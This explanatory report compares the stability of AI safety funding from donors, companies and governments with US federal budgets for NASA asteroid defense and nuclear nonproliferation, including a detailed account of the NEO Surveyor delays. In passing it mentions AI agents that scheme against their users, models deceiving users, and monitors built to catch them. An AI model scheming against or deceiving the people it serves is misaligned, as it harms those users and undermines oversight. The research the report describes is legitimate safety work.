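# How stable is AI safety funding? A comparison with US budgets for asteroid defense and nuclear nonproliferation

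## Who pays for AI safety work and what unstable funding means

AI safety research is technical and policy work that aims to keep AI systems under human control and prevent their harmful use. One large part is alignment, which the British government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes as making sure AI acts as intended. Researchers also study how models work internally (interpretability), test them for dangerous abilities, and build monitors to detect misbehavior. This work requires money for salaries and, increasingly, computing time.

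Philanthropic donors, AI companies and governments pay for AI safety work. The US government has paid for work on asteroid impacts and the spread of nuclear weapons for much longer, through its ordinary annual budget. Whether that funding is steadier than funding for AI safety depends a good deal on what "steady" means.

### The three payers

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. According to its September 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from the small grantmaking platform Manifund, has a wider donor list with thirteen entries, whose expected giving for 2026 totals about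 $1.85 billion. Some of that money is counted twice because donors give through one another, and several entries are guesses, so total funding can only be estimated roughly, at one to two billion dollars a year.

Company money is much harder to estimate, because only what companies promise to outsiders is visible. Manifund lists a commitment by the chipmaker Nvidia, from October 2026, of computing time "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research, and $5 million from the AI training-data company Mercor. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, reported more than $5 million for 11 outside projects in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, including a monitor for AI agents that scheme against their users. Together, these come to tens of millions of dollars a year. The companies' own safety teams probably cost a good deal more, given what their researchers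 earn and how much computing they use, but that spending can't be estimated from these pledges. Company money is also hard to separate from philanthropy. Manifund counts the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, as a donor, and estimates its 2026 giving at $250 million.

Governments fund small technical institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), part of the federal standards agency NIST. Budgets for institutes of this kind are on the order of tens of millions a year. Some projects also combine government and company money. OpenAI put £5.6 million into the British institute's Alignment Project, a research fund that has passed £27 million with help from Microsoft and others.

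### The two comparison programmes

NASA's planetary defence programme looks for asteroids and comets that could hit Earth, works out their orbits and sizes, warns of impacts, and tests ways to deflect them. In 2022 its DART spacecraft changed an asteroid's orbit by crashing into it. NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* puts the programme at $296.7 million in fiscal 2024. Of that, $255.7 million went to NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope due for launch in June 2028. The remaining $41 million covered the telescopes, radar and orbit calculations used in the current search. Astronomers have found about 45 percent of the near-Earth objects larger than 140 metres, which are large enough to devastate a region if they hit.

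The nuclear nonproliferation budget is eight times as large. The money goes to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that also maintains US warheads. It pays for teams that remove weapons-usable material from foreign countries, sensors that detect foreign nuclear explosions, research, and emergency response. The agency's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists $2,396 million for fiscal 2025, $2,367 million for 2026, and a request of $2,390 million for 2027.

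### How to read a federal budget figure

"NASA's asteroid budget" can refer to half a dozen different numbers, and much confusion about stability comes from comparing one kind of number with another. The Congressional Budget Office, which analyses budgets for Congress, provides plain definitions of most of the terms below. A federal fiscal year starts on October 1 and is named for the year it ends, so fiscal 2026 began in October 2025.

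An authorization is a law that creates or continues a programme. It may suggest a sum, but for programmes like these the money comes from an appropriation, a law that lets an agency spend a stated sum on a stated purpose. In 2005, for example, Congress required NASA to find at least 90 percent of near-Earth objects of 140 metres or more by 2020, but specified no funding for the work. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000% in 10 years* (Dreier, 2019) reports that the survey effort languished for years and that the search had reached only 40 percent by January 2019. Congress can also fund a programme without a current authorization. NASA's latest authorization act covers sums only through fiscal 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and Congress has kept appropriating money without a new one.

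Each year's figure starts as a request from the President, which Congress may ignore. The enacted level is the amount Congress finally approves. For fiscal 2026, the White House requested $266.3 million for the NEO Surveyor telescope and Congress approved $300 million, according to *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026). Kiraly lobbies for the Planetary Society, which campaigned for the higher numbers. Congressional committees also put forward figures, which aren't binding unless Congress passes them in the final bill. In May 2026, the earth-science society AGU (2026) reported a committee figure of $283.7 million for the telescope.

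The $300 million for NEO Surveyor is a line item, an amount set aside for a named project. Congress often lists these items in an explanatory statement that accompanies the appropriation, while the law itself funds only broad accounts. For fiscal 2026, Congress added wording that requires NASA to follow the statement.

If Congress has not passed a new appropriation by October 1, it can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap that typically keeps agencies at the previous year's funding level. For fiscal 2025, the stopgap lasted the whole year. NASA's table for that year lists $7,334.2 million for science as a whole but has a dash in place of the planetary defense figure. The table therefore shows that NASA's total science funding held steady, but not whether funding for asteroid defense did.

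Even after Congress enacts a sum, an agency only has permission to spend it. NASA incurs an obligation when it signs a binding contract, such as one with the University of California, Los Angeles, for the team that leads the NEO Surveyor survey. An outlay follows when NASA pays the bill. Money that an agency doesn't obligate in time lapses, so an administration that wants to withhold funds (impoundment) can partly succeed just by delaying.

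Outsiders can wait months to see where an agency's money went. The House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026) records that NASA released its fiscal 2025 spending plan on March 18, 2026, more than five months after that fiscal year ended. As of April 20, more than halfway through fiscal 2026, NASA had not released that year's plan.

Donors' money passes through similar stages, although no law defines the terms donors use for them. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its causes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to a press count relayed by Manifund. Comparing what a donor has committed with what an agency has spent therefore mixes two different stages of funding.

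### Three ways for funding to be unstable

A hypothetical research group studies how to detect when a model is deceiving its users. It has five staff and costs $75,000 a month to run. Its only funding is a 12-month grant of $900,000 that starts each January, and it has savings for two more months.

Suppose the donor renews the grant at $600,000. At the present rate of spending, the money runs out at the end of August. Spread over the full year, it pays for three people and part of a fourth, so at least one person, and probably two, would have to leave. This is ordinary funding volatility, and it shows up in a table of annual totals. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, made a hundred or more grants a year through 2024, totalling $5–6 million annually. Most were between $10,000 and $150,000 and went to individuals and small groups. In 2025 it made 20 grants totalling $1.2 million, and in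 August 2026 its parent organisation closed it and opened a successor.

If the donor renews in full but doesn't pay until April 1, the group goes three months without income. It spends $225,000 in that time and has only $150,000 saved, so it cannot make the March payroll. The staff with the best outside offers will have started talking to other employers well before then. An annual table doesn't show this gap, because it lists $900,000 for both years.

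Such delays are fairly common. The head of the organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the larger AI safety donors, acknowledged that confusion in its 2026 round had delayed decisions and that some applications its evaluators had recommended never went through. In October the fund publicly withdrew a grant it had announced because of statements by the recipient. Schmidt Sciences, another donor, was due to announce decisions on two calls for AI safety proposals in summer 2026, but by November 1 Manifund could find no announced winners from either.

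If a donor goes bankrupt, its estate may also try to recover grants it has already paid, which lawyers call a clawback. If the five-person group had received its whole grant in January, it would have spent $825,000 of it by the end of November. The remainder and its savings would total $225,000, a quarter of what the estate could claim.

The last kind of stability is mission stability, which is whether a funded body keeps its purpose, leaders, staff and freedom to publish. Suppose the full $900,000 arrives on time on January 1, but the donor has become interested in AI-assisted hacking and wants the group to work on that. Perhaps two of the five members know enough about computer security to be useful. The others retrain or leave, leaving a set of test cases for deception half built.

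Federal programmes are at least as exposed to this as grantees are. The National Nuclear Security Administration's 2027 request would raise total nonproliferation funding by 1 percent. Within that total, it would cut Global Material Security, which protects nuclear and radiological material from theft, by 26 percent and raise counterterrorism and incident response by 29 percent. These changes are only proposed, but the total alone does not show them. Kiraly reports that roughly 4,000 people at NASA took a resignation offer in 2025 and that Congress then protected nearly all of the agency's money, which does not by itself bring staff back.

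A change in mission is also harder to establish than a change in funding, because it depends on what the staff work on, and a new name proves little by itself. Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025. Yet the first research fund it launched under the new name offered £5 million for open questions in both safety and security, as described in SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*.

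### Growth can look like volatility

Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments rose by 109 percent in 2025 and should nearly triple in 2026, while the US nonproliferation appropriation fell by 1.2 percent in 2026. On this crude comparison, AI safety funding appears much less stable than nonproliferation funding.

Nearly all of the change in AI safety funding has been upward. The field is very young. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* collects earlier estimates of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017, and about $40 million in 2019 from effective altruism, the charitable movement that supplied most of the early donors. A group whose grant doubles may have trouble hiring fast enough, but that is a different problem from being unable to pay its staff. A fair measure of stability therefore has to separate year-to-year fluctuations from the long-run trend.

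Any measure of funding stability also has to allow for how donors book their grants. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. A $68 million renewal for the research group Epoch AI covers three years of work, so Epoch's income is much steadier than its donor's annual totals suggest. Changes in the records also affect the totals. Manifund's grants database, introduced in *Announcing Trace*, held $2.8 billion of AI safety funding in August 2026 and $3.5 billion by November, and some of that increase is surely due to better record-keeping.

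Federal budget figures can also mislead. NASA's projections cut planetary defense from $346.3 million in fiscal 2027 to $81 million in 2028, a fall of 77 percent, because by then NASA will have built the telescope and will need money mainly to run it. A budget may also stay flat because nobody can change it, even when there is a good reason to. According to Kiraly, NASA's science directorate has almost the same purchasing power as in fiscal 2016. For years after 2005, the asteroid survey had stable funding but too little to find the asteroids by its legal deadline.

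AI safety has many funders, while planetary defense is, for most purposes, one line in one agency's budget. An AI safety research group that loses one donor can try another, but an asteroid survey has almost no such option if Congress stops funding it. However, a particular AI safety group can close even in a year when the field's total funding triples. To a five-person group, the total matters less than whether it can reasonably expect in October that next year's money will arrive by January and support the same work.

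## How Congress sets a research budget, and how the money can still be lost

Each October, the people who run a federal research programme worry, as small grantees do, about whether and when next year's money will arrive. One year's budget takes about two and a half years to go from an agency's first draft to its last contract, and officials outside the programme can change the amount or delay it at nearly every step.

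### From first draft to signed contract

Several budgets are always in progress at once. In June 2026, the executive branch was still reviewing NIST's plan for spending its 2026 money while Congress worked on the 2027 budget and the agency prepared its request for 2028 (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026).

Each agency first drafts its own budget proposal. NIST, for example, sends its draft to its parent, the Department of Commerce, which adjusts it and passes it to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. OMB can cut the proposal, and the agency can appeal. Once the President sends the final request to Congress, agency heads have to defend it in public, even if they originally asked for something different. The request is legally due on the first Monday in February, but the 2027 request came out on April 3, 2026 (Dreier, 2026, *The FY 2027 NASA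 budget request*).

The House and Senate Appropriations Committees then each write twelve bills, one per subcommittee, and amend them in meetings called markups. NASA, NIST and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, share the Commerce-Justice-Science bill with the FBI. Nuclear nonproliferation is in the Energy-Water bill. A dispute over one part of a bill can hold up the rest, so research funding can be delayed by disagreements about other programs. The House subcommittee approved its 2027 Commerce-Justice-Science bill by 8 votes to 6 (McKenzie, 2026). The full committee approved it on May 13 in a party-line vote because Democrats objected to provisions on the Commerce and Justice departments (Smith, 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*).

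Both chambers must then pass the same text. For fiscal 2026 they did so in January, more than three months late, in a three-bill package that covered all the agencies above. Kiraly reports that the House voted 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15.

After the President signs the appropriations bill, OMB apportions the money, releasing it to the agency in portions, usually by quarter or by project. Officials who spend beyond an apportionment violate the Antideficiency Act. The agency also gives Congress a spending plan that divides each account among programmes. New work often has to wait for this plan, so a long review can use up much of the year. NASA had 45 days to prepare its 2026 plan and still had not released it in April. Finally, the agency obligates the money by signing contracts and awarding grants.

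### What "multi-year" money means

Congress votes nearly all of the money for asteroid defense, nonproliferation and NIST one year at a time. These programmes therefore mostly lack the multi-year line items that people sometimes cite when comparing federal programmes with donor-funded ones. Agencies publish figures for later years beside each request, but these are the executive's non-binding plans. Even NEO Surveyor, which has a fixed launch date, has needed a new appropriation every year.

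In an appropriations act, "multi-year" normally describes how long an agency has to obligate the money. For example, the draft bill in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026) provides $590 million for the International Trade Administration for fiscal 2027, of which $102 million "shall remain available until September 30, 2028". The agency has an extra year to sign contracts for the $102 million, but it gets no additional money in 2028. Its authority to obligate the other $488 million ends in September 2027.

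NASA's science account and NIST's laboratories normally have two years to spend their money. The nonproliferation account is better protected because its money stays available until the agency spends it. An administration can withhold one-year money much more easily than money with no expiry date, because it can delay spending until the one-year money expires.

Authorizations can also look like multi-year funding. In 2022 the CHIPS and Science Act authorized $81 billion for NSF over five years, including $20 billion for a new technology directorate. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, recounts that the directorate was created but NSF did not receive the new money.

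Congress can commit money years ahead. A tax-and-spending law passed in July 2025 gave NASA about $10 billion, most of it for human spaceflight, that stays available through fiscal 2032. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law reserves at least $250 million a year for the International Space Station from 2025 to 2029, which is about as close as NASA gets to a multi-year line item. Congress passed the law through reconciliation, a procedure it uses sparingly that lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority.

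### Why most budgets barely move

Congress can change every budget figure every year, but it rarely changes them much. In his 1964 book *The Politics of the Budgetary Process*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that the best guide to this year's budget is last year's. Nobody has time to reconsider thousands of programmes from scratch, so officials accept the existing amount as a base and argue about the increase or cut. Political scientists call this incrementalism.

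Wildavsky used figures that Richard Fenno had collected for 37 domestic agencies over twelve years, 444 annual budget changes in all. About a third of the changes were within 5 percent, but nearly half exceeded 10 percent, so "incremental" seems to understate their size. Only 31 were 50 percent or more.

In 1966 Otto Davis, Michael Dempster and Wildavsky turned the idea into two equations and fitted them to 56 non-defense agencies for 1947 to 1963:

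- this year's request = *b* × last year's appropriation, plus a random term
- this year's appropriation = *a* × this year's request, plus a random term

If an agency always asks for 10 percent more than it last received (*b* = 1.10) and Congress always grants 95 percent of the request (*a* = 0.95), the budget grows by 4.5 percent a year, because 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045. Rules this simple fitted most of the agencies well, but for many of them the multipliers had to change partway through the period, often around a change of administration.

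Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner made those breaks their main subject. *Policy Punctuations*, their 1998 article with James True, examined inflation-adjusted US budget authority, the legal permission to commit money, from 1947 to 1995. The distribution of annual changes had a much taller peak near zero, fewer moderate changes and far more extreme ones than the bell curve that many small, independent pressures would produce. Jones and Baumgartner call this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term borrowed from evolutionary biology.

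Their explanation is that politicians can deal with only a few things at a time. Most programmes continue at roughly last year's level while problems build up. Then a disaster or a campaign forces a committee to look at them, and it makes a large change all at once. A 2009 study by Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues found the same pattern in several Western democracies, and in most of them increases were more likely than cuts to be very large. NASA's asteroid budget, which grew by more than 4,000 percent in ten years, is an extreme example. Ten years of stable funding are therefore weaker evidence about the eleventh than they seem, because budgets that follow this pattern are stable most of the time.

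A research budget can also lose value gradually, without a large cut in any one year. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, from $13.6 billion in fiscal 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003, or about 15 percent growth a year. Then the large increases stopped. In 2013 the budget was about $29.2 billion, only 8 percent higher than in 2003, while the cost of biomedical research had risen by roughly a third. Apart from a one-time $10 billion in the 2009 stimulus law, NIH's purchasing power had fallen by about a fifth, although no single year's cut was larger than about 5 percent.

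Incrementalism rests on political support as well as habit. Members of the appropriations committees often serve for many years, know the programmes and guard their control over spending. Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, reviews twenty years of budgets and concludes that NSF lost its standing in the executive branch while the appropriations committees kept defending it. Widder has long advocated for NSF, but the 2026 and 2027 figures fit this conclusion.

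Contractors and home districts affect budgets too. When the White House tried to cut NASA's budget in 2025, Kiraly counted nearly 85,000 messages to Congress from supporters, who came from every congressional district. Large projects also become harder to cancel as they near completion. The White House's 2027 request would end dozens of science missions, but Dreier finds that it funds NEO Surveyor and two other spacecraft close to launch.

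### The fights over 2026 and 2027

In May 2025 OMB proposed cutting NASA by 24 percent and its science programmes by 47 percent, but Congress refused. In April 2026 the White House asked for nearly the same cuts again. The table shows both rounds in millions of dollars. The figures come from the Congressional Research Service, except those for the 2027 committee bills, which come from Smith.

| | Previous year | Request | House committee | Senate committee | Enacted |
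|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA science, 2026 | 7,334 | 3,908 | 6,000 | 7,300 | 7,250 |
| NASA science, 2027 | 7,250 | 3,894 | 6,000 | 7,430 (draft) | undecided |
| All of NASA, 2026 | 24,838 | 18,809 | 24,838 | 24,900 | 24,438 |
| All of NASA, 2027 | 24,438 | 18,829 | about 24,400 | 24,874 (draft) | undecided |

For 2026, Congress used the previous appropriation as its base for the science budget and more or less ignored the request. The final budget was within $84 million of the previous year's figure and $3.3 billion above the request. In Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky's 1966 equations, *b*, the request as a share of the previous appropriation, fell to 0.53, while *a*, the new appropriation as a share of the request, rose to 1.86. Their product, the new appropriation as a share of the previous one, was still 0.99.

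The pattern extended beyond NASA. The 2026 bills, as they neared passage, contained $188.3 billion for research across the government, according to an American Association for the Advancement of Science analysis cited by Higher Ed Dive. That was 21.3 percent more than the White House wanted and 3.6 percent less than in 2025.

NIST's total budget rose by 60 percent in 2026, from $1,157.0 million to $1,847.1 million, but $663.2 million of the new total consists of earmarks, which are sums that members of Congress direct to particular projects, here mostly outside NIST. Gates and Szakal put the total without earmarks at $1,183.9 million, up 2 percent. Funding for NIST's own laboratory programmes, which include the US AI institute, fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million. The American Institute of Physics's budget tracker, *FY2027 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2026), leaves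 earmarks out of its charts unless it notes otherwise.

The 2027 request for NIST was $854.0 million, 28 percent below the 2026 level excluding earmarks. It would have eliminated a $175 million programme that helps small manufacturers. House appropriators restored that programme in full and added $274.6 million in earmarks. But they proposed $725.4 million for the laboratories, slightly less than the White House had requested and 14 percent less than in 2026. In this bill, at least, support from home districts protected manufacturing centres and local projects better than it protected the laboratories.

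NSF faced the deepest proposed cut, 55 percent. The House proposed $7 billion for NSF and the Senate about $8.83 billion, compared with $8.75 billion enacted for 2026, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation. McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, also reports that the Senate would slightly increase funding for NSF and NASA science, while the House would cut it by 20 and 17 percent, respectively.

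As of early December 2026, Congress has not finished any of the twelve spending bills for 2027. The Senate Appropriations Committee released its Commerce-Justice-Science draft on November 12, six months after the House committee's vote. The draft includes $1.1 billion for NIST, according to the Senate committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The Senate committee released its last five bills on November 16.

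Agencies are running on a stopgap funding measure that expires on December 11. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Appropriations Committee, expects another one lasting until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Last year's final figure for NASA science was $50 million below the Senate committee's and $1.25 billion above the House committee's. The 2027 figure also seems likely to be closer to the Senate committee's, though that inference rests on only one year.

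### When Congress misses the deadline

A continuing resolution is an appropriations law, and it can help an agency the White House wants to cut. The current one passed the House on September 1, 2026, by 370 votes to 48. Smith (2026) reports in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* that it keeps NASA at its 2026 level of $24.4 billion, rather than the $18.8 billion the White House requested. While it lasts, it also bars OMB from implementing a new rule on how agencies award grants, which critics say would let politics decide who gets them.

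Stopgap budgets usually forbid new projects and freeze funding for growing ones, unless Congress writes in an exception. They can also omit how much each part of an agency gets, which gives the executive branch much more freedom to move money among those parts. The year-long stopgap for 2025 did this for NASA's science divisions.

If the stopgap also lapses, the Antideficiency Act requires agencies to suspend nonessential work. In October 2013 the whole government ran out of annual funding for 16 days, and NASA sent home about 97 percent of its employees. The shutdown of December 2018 to January 2019 lasted 35 days. It closed most of NASA, NSF and the Department of Commerce, but not the Department of Energy or its nonproliferation programme, because Congress had passed the Energy-Water bill in September. The 2025 shutdown began on October 1 and lasted 43 days, a record at the time. Two more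 followed in early 2026, and the second left the Department of Homeland Security without funding for 76 days, Trapnell reports. The January package had already funded NASA, NIST and the nuclear agency for the year.

A shutdown mostly delays work, since Congress normally restores the funding. A 2019 law guarantees back pay to federal employees, but not to employees of contractors.

The 2013 sequester cancelled part of agencies' funding five months into the fiscal year. The Budget Control Act of 2011 contained automatic cuts meant to be so unpleasant that Congress would agree on a better way to reduce the deficit. Congress failed to agree, and President Obama ordered the cuts on March 1, 2013. They took about 5 percent from most non-defense programmes and nearly 8 percent from defense, which for this purpose included nuclear nonproliferation. NIH lost $1.55 billion. Agencies had to find a full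 year's savings in the remaining seven months. The law applied the same percentage to every programme in an account, so strong support for a particular programme did little to protect it.

### Money withheld after the vote

The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits when a President can hold back money that Congress has appropriated. Congress passed it after President Nixon refused to spend billions of dollars. The President may delay spending for certain reasons, such as saving money through efficiency, but not because he disagrees with the policy. To cancel funds, he must ask Congress, which has 45 days to approve the request. In 2019 the Office of Management and Budget held back about $214 million in military aid to Ukraine. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that this broke the law, but only in January 2020, months after the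 aid had resumed.

In a pocket rescission, the President sends the request so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before Congress's 45 days are up. On September 25, 2026, with five days left in the fiscal year, the White House did this with money for refugee services, migrant students, minority businesses and other programmes. *Trump administration uses rare authority to claw back nearly $1B in spending* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News, puts the total at nearly $1 billion. *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank critical of the move, counts roughly $800 million in 11 accounts. None of the programmes in the Associated Press story belongs to NASA, NIST or the nuclear agency.

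The legality of pocket rescissions remains unsettled in practice. The administration cites President Carter's use of one in 1977, although Carter had first proposed that cancellation well before the deadline. GAO and Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, call them illegal. In 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration withhold $4.9 billion in foreign aid while a lawsuit continued, giving weight to the President's authority over foreign affairs. Domestic research would be a different case. Still, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities expects the new lawsuit to take a long time, and a research group can't pay salaries in the meantime with money it might win back later.

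OMB can get much of the same effect without announcing anything by slowly apportioning funds, that is, releasing them to agencies, which the Antideficiency Act puts it in charge of doing. In 2026 it held back money for months from the Institute of Education Sciences, the Education Department's research arm. Lieberman (2026) reports in *Ed. Dept. Risks Letting $180 Million for Research Expire as Deadline Looms* that on September 2 the institute still had $180 million to spend before the end of the month. It got more than $170 million out in time, according to Lieberman (2026) in *Ed. Dept. Meets Research Spending Deadline*, so annual spending figures would look almost normal despite the delay.

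NSF had a worse year. Quinn's *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (2026) reports that in late September the agency was more than $1 billion behind its usual pace of awards. Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) cites a *New York Times* finding that NSF withheld $1.4 billion over the year, about a fifth of its main research budget. AIP's *THE WEEK OF OCT 5, 2026* (2026) puts the unspent amount at $1 billion. NSF's research money normally lasts two years, so the agency may still award some of it in 2027.

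An agency that loses its grant staff may be unable to spend its budget even if OMB releases every dollar. In 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services laid off the people who administered grants at its Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, and new awards fell over the following months. GAO ruled in *Department of Health and Human Services*, a legal decision of October 7, 2026, that this was not an ordinary administrative delay and that the department had unlawfully impounded the money. The decision came a week after the next fiscal year ended.

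A laboratory can lose grant money even after an agency has promised it. Federal grant rules let an agency end an award that no longer serves its priorities, if the terms of the award allow it. NSF began mass terminations in April 2025 and cancelled more than 1,500 grants within a few months. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) reports that DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, helped initiate the terminations, and that the White House also flagged awards to cut.

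Congress can help protect a research budget by writing stricter appropriations acts. GAO notes that committee instructions bind an agency only if the appropriations act incorporates them, and the 2026 act did this for NASA. The act also requires NASA to spend "no less than" the stated amount on each science division. Kiraly calls this a legal backstop against impoundment and adds that OMB did not impound any science mission's money in 2025.

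NSF's research account was $7,176.5 million in both 2024 and 2026, but its six traditional research directorates lost a combined 16 percent while its technology directorate grew by 46 percent, according to Widder. Social science lost 40 percent. Congress had said that no directorate should fall more than 5 percent below its 2024 level, and all six did. The Senate committee's 2027 report objects to these cuts, but the bill it accompanies is still a draft.

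## The asteroid defense budget and the delays to NEO Surveyor

NASA's planetary defense budget grew eightyfold between fiscal 2009 and 2024, from $3.7 million to $296.7 million. Nearly all the growth since 2014 went to two spacecraft, first DART and then NEO Surveyor. Funding for the current asteroid search, which mostly uses telescopes on the ground, has stayed near $40 million in most years since 2014. As with NSF's research account, the total gives little idea of how funding changed within it.

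### From $4 million to $300 million

In the first years after Congress ordered the asteroid survey in 2005, NASA spent less than $4 million a year on it. The money paid for observing time on telescopes around the world. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) notes that NASA spent less on the survey than on travel for its headquarters staff.

The first big increase came in the 2011 request, for $20.8 million. A National Research Council report had recently set out what a better-funded search could achieve, but Dreier thinks human spaceflight mattered more. The Obama administration had just cancelled a planned return to the Moon and wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid, so NASA needed to know which asteroids they could reach. Congress provided only $7.8 million for 2011, a year it funded entirely through stopgap measures, and then $20.4 million for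 2012. The budget line doubled again in 2014, when NASA proposed moving a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to visit. The evidence for this explanation is partly just timing, but NASA's budget documents also cited the astronaut missions as a reason for both increases. The meteor that injured more than 1,000 people in Chelyabinsk, Russia, in February 2013 probably didn't cause the second increase, because the White House had already settled its request.

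DART is the spacecraft that NASA crashed into an asteroid in 2022. Congress funded it in 2017 and 2018, before NASA formally proposed the mission. Dreier suspects that local interests were the reason. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which managed DART, was finishing a solar probe and had no other planetary mission of its own to work on next. By 2019, DART took up $98 million of the $157 million asteroid defense budget.

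The table below gives figures for selected years in millions of dollars. The figures through 2019 come from Dreier, those for 2023 from the NASA Office of Inspector General's audit *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), and those for 2024 onward from NASA's 2025 budget plan. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Fiscal year | Whole line | Largest project | Everything else |
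|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | none | 3.7 |
| 2012 | 20.4 | none | 20.4 |
| 2014 | 40.5 | none | 40.5 |
| 2017 | 60.0 | DART, 16.1 | 43.9 |
| 2019 | 157.0 | DART, 98.0 | 59.0 |
| 2023 | 135.5 | NEO Surveyor, 90.0 | 45.5 |
| 2024 | 296.7 | NEO Surveyor, 255.7 | 41.0 |
| 2026 (request) | 304.2 | NEO Surveyor, 266.3 | 38.0 |
| 2027 (plan) | 346.3 | NEO Surveyor, 305.5 | 40.8 |
| 2028 (plan) | 81.0 | NEO Surveyor, 37.1 | 44.0 |

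Between 2023 and 2024 the asteroid defense budget more than doubled, but funding for everything other than NEO Surveyor fell by $4.5 million. Officials at two observatories told the inspector general that overdue maintenance was hampering their search, and one of the observatories needs to replace two old cameras. In May 2025 the planetary defense office still had only one full-time civil servant, the same number that ran the much smaller asteroid programme in 2014.

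### How NEO Surveyor fell behind

Many asteroids reflect little visible light, but the Sun warms them, so they glow in the infrared. Earth's atmosphere blocks much of that glow, and telescopes on the ground can't see asteroids that approach from the direction of the Sun. An infrared telescope in space avoids both problems. In 2019 NASA officials predicted that 90 percent of the asteroids larger than 140 metres could be found 15 years sooner with such a telescope than with ground telescopes.

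For more than a decade after the 2005 law, NASA had no funded mission to do this. In August 2016, a team completed a concept study for an infrared telescope called the Near-Earth Object Camera. But NASA's science directorate mostly chooses missions for what they could reveal about the solar system, which puts a telescope that looks for hazards at a disadvantage. The inspector general cites a NASA advisory group's view that the mission struggled to win selection because scientists saw little value in planetary defense work.

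NASA reorganized the project as NEO Surveyor in 2020, the year of Congress's deadline. The project didn't get the funding it had requested from NASA in fiscal 2021, and its schedule slipped. In May 2021 NASA approved the start of preliminary design, with an estimated total cost of $896 million to $991 million and a launch planned between February and June 2026.

Spending on a spacecraft normally rises steeply when construction starts, and NASA expected NEO Surveyor to need $174.2 million in fiscal 2023. The White House requested only about $40 million for that year and delayed the launch to 2028. Congress restored part of the money, bringing the total to $90 million, about half of what NASA had expected to need. In late 2022 NASA adopted a new baseline, the official cost and schedule against which it measures a project. The new baseline was a total cost of $1,595.1 million and a launch no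 later than June 2028.

An internal NASA study drafted in 2023 found that asteroid missions had lost out to high-profile programmes such as Mars Sample Return, an attempt to bring Martian rock to Earth. NASA never released the study, because it expected its leadership to object. Congress ended Mars Sample Return in the 2026 budget, Kiraly reports.

NEO Surveyor has fared much better since then. Although the White House wanted to halve NASA's science budget in 2026, it requested 4 percent more for NEO Surveyor than the telescope had received in 2024. Congress then raised the amount to $300 million. If the rest of the planetary defense budget received the $38 million requested for it, the total was about $338 million.

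As of May 2026, NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026) listed the telescope's launch date as no earlier than September 2027. A launch that month would be nine months ahead of the commitment NASA made in 2022, but 15 to 19 months behind the dates it gave in 2021.

### What the delay cost

NEO Surveyor's estimated total cost rose by between $604 million and $699 million from 2021 to late 2022, an increase of at least 61 percent. The inspector general attributes the increase to funding constraints. The delay probably added less than the full amount, because the 2021 estimate came before preliminary design, and estimates made that early often rise even when funding is steady.

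The contracts give a firmer, though partial, figure for the cost of the delay. With less money than planned in 2023, the project kept working on its infrared instrument, the riskiest part, and postponed work on the spacecraft that carries it. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which manages the project, then had to renegotiate its agreements with Space Dynamics Laboratory, which supplies parts of the instrument and tests it, and with BAE Systems, which builds the spacecraft. The new terms alone added $136 million, more than the $84.2 million in spending that the government had put off in 2023.

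The project also had little money in reserve, which spacecraft budgets normally include for unforeseen problems. In 2023 Congress capped most discretionary spending, the part of the federal budget it decides each year, and NASA allocated no reserves to NEO Surveyor until fiscal 2025. In March 2025, covering the known risks would have taken more than the entire reserve. The project later moved $35 million forward from 2026, partly from savings on its launch vehicle, according to GAO's *NASA* (2026), an annual review of the agency's largest projects.

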